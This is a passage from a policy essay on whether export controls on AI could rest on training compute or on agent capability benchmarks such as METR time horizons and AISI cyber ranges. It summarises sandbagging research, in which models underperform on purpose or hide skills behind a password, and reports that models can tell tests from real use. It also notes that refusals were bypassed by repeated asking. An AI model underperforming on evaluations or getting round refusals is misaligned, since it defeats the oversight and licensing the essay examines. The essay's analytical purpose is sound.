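Estimates of the gain vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, collects three estimates that roughly agree that the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. At the slowest of these rates, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations two years later using 1.25 × 10^25. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the gain at 16 to 60 times a year. It looks only at the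 most efficient model to reach each capability level so far. This method is rougher, but it fits the export question better because officials want to know how little compute a determined latecomer would need to reach a level that others have already reached. Even at 16 times a year, a latecomer could match the 10^26 model after one year with about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both the EU and US thresholds.

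Some of the gain comes from data, which a count of operations does not measure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each of those years, trained small models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models by 3.7. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the US threshold, so the split may be different at the frontier. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones.

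Distillation also lets latecomers build capable models with less compute. A developer has a strong model produce answers and trains a smaller model on them, so the smaller model picks up skills developed with someone else's training compute. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained several small open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its large reasoning model R1. One with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on various benchmarks. A rule could add the large model's compute to the small model's total, but a regulator would have trouble finding out which model's answers went into the training data.

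Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between pretraining and capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. Their general capability scores were 127 and 149, and reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. A threshold that counted only pretraining would probably have treated them alike. Counting reinforcement learning too would partly fix this, but a count of operations still cannot distinguish training a model to write poetry from training it to operate a computer.

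Capability also depends on computing at run time. A finished model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. If the 400-billion-parameter model writes 10 million tokens while trying and checking many approaches to one hard problem, it uses about 8 × 10^18 operations. That is less than a ten-millionth of its training compute, but it can determine whether the model solves the problem. The user pays for these operations, often long after the export. They matter most for agents, because a scaffold calls the model repeatedly.

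### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's data on pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The data bear on how long a fixed threshold can last. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. Researchers often express it as "perplexity", roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. Pachocki proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards.

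METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, analysed OpenAI's tests of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity, which is lower for better models, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

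How this affects a threshold depends on the cause. If OpenAI used far more computing power, a line at 10^26 would still work as intended, and more models would cross it. If the improvement came mostly from better methods or data, a model just below the line today is much stronger than one just below it a year ago. The loss figures are consistent with either explanation. But scaling laws, the observed relationships between compute and loss, suggest that each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute, so a sevenfold acceleration from hardware alone would have required an extraordinary increase. Better methods or data therefore seem likely to have contributed.

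The steep part of the curve may have a less dramatic explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the research accumulated over that time all at once. If so, the steep part reflects catching up, and the curve will flatten. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a suspicion that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. He doubts this but does not rule it out, because OpenAI's test sample was small. The new trend also rests on less than a year of data from one company.

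At the rate METR measured, a threshold set in January would be as outdated by December as one left unchanged for about seven years at the 2022 to 2025 pace. Even at half that rate, yearly revisions would struggle to keep up.

Regulators could use loss instead of raw compute as the control parameter, since loss reflects better methods and data. Mowshowitz sees two obvious problems with this. The first is that loss covers only pretraining. He reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. The second is that scores from different developers are hard to compare because their models divide text into tokens differently and learn from different data.

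Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the equivalent curve for Anthropic, the company he co-founded. Kaplan values loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to Lorica, one is that developers would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. He is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models. If it does, a loss threshold would still go out of date, though more slowly than a compute threshold.

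### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds concede much of this. Pistillo and colleagues accept that training compute does not track every risk and is not a precise guide to how harmful a model may be. They want regulators to use a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and to be able to update it. Heim and Koessler would also use compute to choose which models to examine, but not as the sole basis for deciding which safeguards a developer needs. Nobody has the staff to test every model, and a filter reduces the number to a few dozen.

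This reply deals well with false alarms, since the developer of a harmless model above the line loses only some time and money on tests. It deals less well with dangerous models below the line, which are never tested. Better methods, distillation and run-time computing all produce this second kind of error. Regulators could lower the threshold to compensate. But if latecomers gain a factor of 16 or more each year, a line that started at 10^26 would have to drop below 10^24 within two years, and regulators would be examining many ordinary models.

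The filter argument also fits reporting rules better than export rules. The executive order required companies to send the government information about models above the compute threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule instead required a licence, which officials would presumptively refuse to buyers from most of the world, without any test of whether the model could do anything dangerous. For compute to work as a filter on a control list, the entry would need a second condition based on capability, just as the entry for five-axis mills specifies precision as well as the number of axes.

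## What agent benchmarks measure and whether a rule could use them

A control-list entry that combined training compute with a capability condition would need a test for that capability. For agents, the best-known candidate is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR introduced it to track AI progress, so a regulator would be using it for a new purpose.

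### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run up to thirty times faster. Software scores the results.

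METR then paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks and timed them. It defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person took an hour and another took four, the geometric mean would be two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average would be two and a half. For tasks without a successful human attempt, researchers estimated the length.

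Next, each agent attempts each task several times, originally about eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Agents pass less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to each agent's results. The formula is simplest when written in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

**odds of success = (h / t)^β**

Here t is the task's length, h is the agent's time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds of success are 1 to 1, or 50%. Suppose an agent has a horizon of four hours and a β of 1. Its odds are 4 to 1, or 80%, on a one-hour task and 1 to 4, or 20%, on a sixteen-hour task. With the same horizon but a β of 0.6, it would reach 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter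 than their 50% horizons.

METR estimates the uncertainty by repeating the calculation on thousands of artificial datasets. It builds each one by randomly drawing groups of related tasks, then tasks, then attempts, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons forms the confidence interval. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, because the benchmark has few very long tasks and the human times for those are often guesses.

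A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. The agent's chance of success averages about 50% on tasks of that length, but it varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it passed roughly a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

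### From one hour to 27

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. In March 2025, the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour.

Taken at face value, those two horizons imply a doubling every 4.2 months. The difference from 3.6 could mean that progress sped up during the period, but METR also changed the tasks, and two numbers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. An earlier revision of the tasks greatly changed the horizons of models that had not themselves changed. When METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell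 by 57%, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the human times for the November tasks are mostly estimates.

Increasing an AI's time horizon by the same factor isn't always equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly any harder for them than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

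The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tried several ways of handling uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error matters little to a forecaster who wants the slope, but it matters to a licensing officer who has to decide about a single product at a particular time.

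### Computer control, tool use and paid work

METR's tasks mostly involve code. OSWorld, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether an agent can operate a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard by looking at screenshots. Its 369 tasks include jobs such as updating a bookkeeping spreadsheet from a folder of receipts. A script checks whether the resulting files or settings are correct. At launch, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model about 12%. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.7% on a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified.

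An agent can be much better at one kind of work than another. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to fields other than software, including computer use and self-driving. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models were poor at reading screens (METR, 2026). A rule that specified only "a time horizon of ten hours" would leave out the most important part of the definition, which is the kind of work being measured.

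τ-bench, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), is a common test of tool use. The agent acts as a customer-service representative for a shop or an airline, and another language model plays the customer. The agent has to follow the company's written policy on matters such as refunds, and use tools to look up and change orders. It passes if the database ends in the correct state. At launch, the best agents passed fewer than half of the tasks and had less than a 25% chance of passing the same shop task in all of eight attempts. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was passing about nine in ten shop tasks on a successor version. A test with scores this close to the maximum can't be used to set a threshold for leading models.

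Scores on the Remote Labor Index are further from the maximum. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as animation, architecture and game development. Half of them had taken the freelancer more than 11 hours. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

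Human judges can assess work that no script could score, but two panels may disagree, which is a problem for a legal test. Automatic scoring is more consistent but favours tidy tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and about 9 minutes for Google.

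Those ratios probably overstate the problem. The long horizons in Naam's comparison were converted from a general capability index, not measured by METR, and some of the work that employees hand to an agent may be impossible for anyone. The direction is still believable, since OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. METR's November tests also included work that needs judgement, such as designing an AI evaluation for METR's own research, and its staff found none of the models' designs good enough. An exporter and a licensing officer could therefore both cite data and still disagree by a factor of 30 about the same agent's time horizon.

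### Could an exporter measure a horizon?

Time horizons are far less precise than the measurements used to classify milling machines. The top of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is more than twelve times the bottom. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a twelvefold increase takes about thirteen months. If a rule had set its threshold at 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model was above or below it.

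Some of the uncertainty comes from choices that a regulator could settle in a rule. METR (2026) found in a March analysis of its own method that using other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the tasks that METR had published cut the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to about 7. A control list could specify one curve and one set of tasks, much as entry 2B001 specifies how to average the readings from five machines. But this would not fix the shortage of long tasks. The January 2026 set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them.

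The formula can also give a better model a shorter horizon, which would be hard to defend in a licensing dispute. When METR recalculated the result for Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the best-fitting curve is steeper with no failures on easy tasks. *How to game the METR plot* describes a similar oddity in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed almost 60% of tasks between one and two hours long but received a horizon of 59 minutes because it failed everything between two and four hours. A developer could thus bring a product under a threshold by making it more reliable at short tasks. Fitting a different curve would reduce this problem, but exporters' lawyers would presumably look for other flaws in the formula.

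A more basic difficulty is that the tests have to stay secret. METR keeps most of its tasks private because developers can train models on any task that software can grade. An exporter can't run a secret test, and a public test would soon stop measuring anything useful, so a government laboratory or an approved contractor would have to do the testing. METR's process takes at least one to two weeks and about 1,000 runs, and its staff check suspicious successes for cheating. That seems feasible for the few dozen models a compute filter might select, but much less so for every agent product that companies build on them.

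### Scaffolds, computing budgets and deliberate failure

When METR moved its tests from one evaluation system to another, it ran five models on the same tasks in both, which gives some evidence of how much the software around a model changes its score.

| Model | Horizon in the old system | Horizon in the new system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
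| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old system, which METR took as a sign that both models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and prompts. On the revised task set, three models showed hardly any difference. A commenter in the forum thread *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says that METR also tried Codex and Claude Code, the coding scaffolds that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, and found no significant advantage over its own scaffold.

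So the differences in results between competent general scaffolds seem to be smaller than the error bars. This weakens one objection to testing before export, that the recipient could write better software around the model. It doesn't remove the objection, because these comparisons cover only general scaffolds that existed at the time, and a recipient may build a new one for a single purpose.

The computing budget is harder to standardise. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gave AI agents and human experts the same machine-learning research tasks. The best agents scored four times as high as the people with a total of two hours per task, but the people scored twice as high as the best agent with 32 hours. Those agents are now old, but the reversal shows that a score means little unless the budget is reported with it. METR sets limits on time and tokens and checks whether the model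 had enough. A regulator would also have to guess how much a foreign buyer would be willing to spend, which depends on the buyer, not the item.

Developers like high scores, so they normally support elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. A licence threshold gives developers a reason to want low scores instead. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while keeping their normal scores on general ones. They also trained models to hide a capability until the user supplied a password. Their tests used questions rather than long agent tasks, but an exporter could try the same method on an agent to get past export controls, as Toshiba Machine did with false paperwork.

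A model might also underperform without any instruction from its developer. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use far better than chance, though not as well as people could. A tester therefore can't assume that a model will behave the same way after export, even though recognising a test doesn't by itself lower a score. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because an agent that completes a 20-hour task has shown that it can, while one that fails may have lacked the ability, the tools or the budget, or may have underperformed.

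### How quickly a threshold would drift

At one doubling every 3.6 months, horizons grow about tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after the January revision, had already estimated the same pace and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The November figure shows no slowdown so far.

Suppose a regulator had set the threshold at a time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026, matching the best models, and that ordinary office products trail the best models by nine months. Those products would have had time horizons of a little under five hours that November. They would reach 27 hours in August 2027, when the best models would be at about 150. The threshold would then cover the software that companies buy to process invoices. If products trail by only six months, this would happen in May 2027.

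Regulators could set a higher threshold, but it would have to be ten times higher for each extra year it was meant to stay ahead of the frontier. A threshold meant to last three years would have to be 27,000 hours, or more than thirteen years of full-time work, and nobody can time people on tasks that long. Even before the November update, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

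A fixed horizon threshold continues to cover dangerous models but also covers more harmless ones over time. A compute threshold has the opposite problem, because better methods let developers build dangerous models with less compute than the threshold. The horizon threshold's error is safer if security is the only concern. In practice, though, a licensing office that has to process applications for ordinary office software has less time for the cases that matter, and foreign suppliers gain customers from the delay.

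A relative threshold would work better than a fixed one. The AI Diffusion Rule tied its compute threshold to the best published model, and a rule on agents could do the same. For example, it could cover an agent only if its time horizon is at least four times that of the best agent built on openly available weights. Testers would run both agents on the same tasks. METR's errors are correlated between models, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every score, so the ratio of the two horizons would be more precise than either horizon alone. At the current pace of progress, a factor of four corresponds to a lead of about seven months.

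### Dangerous agents and office assistants

Such a ratio would show which agents are ahead, but a government also needs to know which of them could help an attacker or a weapons programme. The general benchmarks were not designed to measure that. A high score on τ-bench shows that an agent follows refund policies, and one on OSWorld shows that it handles spreadsheets well. An agent could top the Remote Labor Index by doing well at animation and architectural drawing. METR's set includes cybersecurity tasks, but the horizon combines them with everything else, so an agent that excels at attacking networks can receive the same number as one that excels at data processing, a defect shared by the 2009 entry for five-axis mills.

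A low general score is only a partly reliable way to clear agents as too weak to worry about. METR's long tasks are hard to split into independent pieces, but a person directing an attack can do the planning and give the agent only the short jobs. A specialised agent may also be far better in its own field than its general score suggests.

The 50% mark suits neither office work nor hacking very well. METR points out that some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, and a firm that lets an agent pay its suppliers would presumably want similar reliability. An intruder who can attack many networks needs much less. If an agent has a one-in-five chance of breaking into each network, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. An office buyer therefore needs to know how long a task the agent can complete almost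 every time, while an intruder needs to know how long a task it can complete occasionally. METR says measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, more than its whole January 2026 set. Horizons at low success rates are easier to measure, but a regulator would want to measure them on hacking tests rather than on a mixture of office work and programming.

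## What cyber evaluations show about scale and action

A rule based on action has a better chance of working for cyberattacks than for other dangerous fields. An intruder breaks into a network by taking a series of actions on computers, so a test can measure an agent on the harmful task itself instead of a stand-in, and software can usually check whether the attack worked. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has run such tests since 2023, and its results can be used to compare scale and action as dividing lines.

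### From quiz questions to whole networks

The simplest tests are sets of questions. WMDP, a public benchmark from 2024, includes nearly 2,000 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. AISI also started by questioning models in a chat window, then moved to harder tests as the models improved. A model can do well on questions without being able to carry out an attack.

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model gets tools and must exploit a deliberately flawed system to retrieve hidden text, the "flag". AISI has 96 such tasks at four difficulty levels. The easiest suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest, the expert tasks, usually require ten or more years' experience. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s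 cyber capabilities*.

Other tests use flaws from real software. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes one that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, built from recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The agent receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and the program's protections stay switched on. The agent passes if it makes the program run code the agent has chosen within three attempts. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, passed 81.0% of the tasks. Because the flaws were already public and the agent had a hint, a pass doesn't show that it could have found the flaw unaided.

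A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent has to link many steps. AISI's "The Last Ones" simulates a small company's network of about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed "Cooling Tower", an industrial range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

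Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, including all 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

### Do scores follow training compute?

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the training compute of their leading models, so outsiders cannot plot cyber scores against it. Comparisons between particular models are more informative. NIST, the US standards agency, gave several models from 2025 the same tests, including MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), Cybench (capture-the-flag exercises), and CVE-Bench (tasks using real, publicly known flaws).

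| Model | MMLU-Pro | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 90.2% | 46.9% | 66.7% |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, open weights) | 85.5% | 49.5% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 89.0% | 35.5% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.5% | 16.7% | 26.7% |

Both DeepSeek models have 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek gave the later one more training after pretraining, and its Cybench score more than doubled while its multiple-choice score barely changed. The largest gpt-oss model has about 117 billion parameters, roughly a sixth as many, yet it scored almost three times as high on Cybench as the original R1. It had the highest Cybench score of the four models and the lowest multiple-choice score.

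A smaller model can match larger ones, though not necessarily on every test. On Cybench, a capture-the-flag benchmark, gpt-oss scored slightly higher than Opus 4, which is presumably much larger, but it scored 24 points lower on real vulnerabilities. A regulator who looked only at capture-the-flag scores would have treated the two models as equally capable.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning and other late-stage training. K3 had scored 33.3% on Moonshot's test of real flaws. A rule based on parameter count would have put both models in the same class. The added training increased total compute, but Moonshot did not publish by how much, and both models could easily fall on the same side of a compute threshold.

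K3 also shows that size does not guarantee skill. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, but The Decoder reports that it trails leading US models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws.

Training compute still matters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that models trained with more compute score higher at any given run-time budget. The analysis covers general ability and not hacking alone, but it's hard to see why hacking would be an exception. Compute could therefore still serve as a first filter, though the cyber results count against using it to decide which of the models it selects are dangerous.

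The Wassenaar Arrangement's criteria include whether an item is available elsewhere, so it also matters how long other developers take to catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared downloadable models with the best closed ones. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, performed as well on narrow tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and as well on cyber ranges as one released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

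If that pattern holds, an export control on a leading closed model would keep its hacking ability from foreign buyers for about six months. The delay could be longer for models like Mythos Preview, which were an unusually large jump, and AISI declined to assume that open models would match that jump on the same schedule. Six months is short for an export control, but defenders can use the time to find and repair flaws.

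### What tools and run-time budget add

A model without tools cannot complete a range unless a person carries out its instructions, but it is less clear how much a better scaffold adds to an adequate one. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that cyber risk comes from the whole system of model, scaffold, tools and autonomy, and that testing models alone "materially understates the risk". Booz Allen sells cyber services to governments, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But AISI also says that its results with a simple scaffold understate what models could do with a stronger one.

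The evidence on run-time budget is much better. AISI found that every doubling of the number of tokens an agent may use adds about the same number of percentage points to its success rate:

**success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)**

Here a is a constant for the model and set of tasks, and b is the gain from each doubling. The formula can hold only over a limited range, since no success rate exceeds 100%. Suppose b is 5 percentage points and a model succeeds 30% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, AISI's usual limit for narrow tasks. Raising the limit to the 100 million tokens AISI allows on its ranges, about 5.3 doublings, would lift the success rate to about 57% without changing the model's weights.

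Sources differ on how far this continues. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the study behind AISI's first two ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found no plateau. MIRI found that general performance levelled off after a certain number of tokens. Much of the difference is probably due to the kind of work tested. According to The Decoder, AISI found that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. On a medical benchmark, where it can't, every model levelled off within the standard budget. A fixed test budget therefore seems especially misleading for hacking.

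Longer tasks also need disproportionately more tokens. Across 78 of AISI's cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, agents needed thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest narrow tasks on every attempt under the 2.5-million-token limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

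Run-time compute can also partly replace training compute. MIRI estimates that a developer who trains with a tenth of the compute can make up for it by using about 25 times as much at run time. This substitution works less well on long, difficult tasks, where larger models gain more from each token. That may be one reason open models lag further behind on AISI's ranges than on its narrow tasks. However, AISI cautions that it has few ranges and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or planning ability.

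None of this costs an attacker much. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also weaker, but a buyer could run it seventy times for the price of one Opus run. The government should therefore set a high token limit in a licensing test, because a low one would save it a little money but leave it knowing very little about what a foreign buyer could do.

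### Removing a skill without shrinking the model

A model's hacking ability can depend on its training data as well as its size, so a developer can try to reduce that ability without making the model smaller. Moonshot did this before it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its staff had noticed that the model's ability to exploit flaws rose steadily as late-stage training grew, although Moonshot had not set out to build a hacking model. They traced the rise to security material in mid-training, in which a developer continues pretraining on selected data, and in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

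| Model | Score on Moonshot's exploit test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports these scores, all from Moonshot's own tests. Comparing the two versions of K3.1 Pro is especially useful because developers rarely publish results for the same model with and without a dangerous part of its training.

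The removal worked, but not very well. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, which would make little difference to an attacker who can try several flaws. The released model was still more than twice as successful as K3. It also remained very good at programming, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Maier concludes that the hacking ability came with broad coding data. Hacking and programming both require understanding a large program, noticing where it goes wrong and testing a theory about it, so a developer can't remove these skills without ruining the product.

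The 9.5-point cut was enough if judged by Moonshot's narrower aim of not extending what freely available models could do. By Moonshot's own count, the released version scored below DeepSeek's model.

A capability threshold would give developers a reason to remove security material from training data, which a compute threshold does not. But it could also reward very small cuts. If an export rule controlled models that scored above 85% on this test, Moonshot would have needed a licence for the uncut version but not for the version it released. Moonshot could then have stopped removing data as soon as the score fell below 85%. Whoever receives the weights can also train the model on security material again, so the results of a test before export may soon be out of date.

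Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, which leaves the ability in place but makes it harder to use. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) tried 1,849 misuse prompts on several models. The leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer to 44% of them. Every leading closed model did so for under 16%, and the two best for under 1%. But refusals offer little protection once someone has the weights. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again, and it notes that someone who has the weights can often reverse refusal training.

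A rule therefore has to specify which version testers should examine. For an export of weights, it makes sense to test the model without its safeguards, because the recipient can remove them. With service access, the provider keeps control of the safeguards, so a test with them switched on is closer to what a foreign customer would get. The same model could reasonably need a licence in one form and not in the other.

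### Attack and defence as one skill

The dispute over intrusion software showed that defenders also write exploits and break into networks, with the owner's permission. The skills that AISI and Moonshot measure are therefore dual-use in the strict sense. Civilian and hostile users want the same thing from the model and differ in whether they then report the flaw or use it.

Defenders already benefit on a large scale. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in November 2026 that AI allowed people to find and fix flaws "faster than ever". His example, reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), was the Linux kernel project, which had repaired more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. AI may not have found all of them, but a rule that kept capable models from foreign software companies would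 leave some flaws unfixed in programs that the exporting country also uses.

Moonshot made a similar argument for publishing its weights, citing teams that maintain old code that rarely gets a security review. Oathout and colleagues add that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders, and they count it as a failure when the model refuses a legitimate request.

But equal access to AI may still benefit attackers more than defenders. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An intruder loses little if an agent crashes a victim's server, while a hospital that lets an agent change its own network has to worry about what else might stop working and who approved the change. Even after a flaw is found and fixed, every user of the software still has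 to install the repair.

Attackers and defenders can use the same tools as well as the same skills. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has found attackers combining cheap open models with scaffolds that security firms wrote for testing networks with permission. A capability score of 81% shows that a model can exploit flaws, but not whether a bank or a spy agency wants to use it. A control-list entry based on hacking ability would therefore still need end-use controls, or a licence exception for defenders like the one the United States wrote in 2021.

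### Test networks and defended ones

The Last Ones is an easier target than a well-run company. AISI built weaknesses into the network, gave the agent access at the start, and left out security staff and intrusion-detection software. Agents were not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

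Zero Energy closes part of this gap. AISI built it in consultation with the NCSC and gave it stronger security controls. AISI planted no route through it, so the agents had to find one that the designers did not know about. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the design also went through a security review of the kind a real business might commission. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, but its true success rate could be below 100%, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would manage twelve in a row about one time in twenty. Even a 78% success rate would be remarkable against a network built to resist attack.

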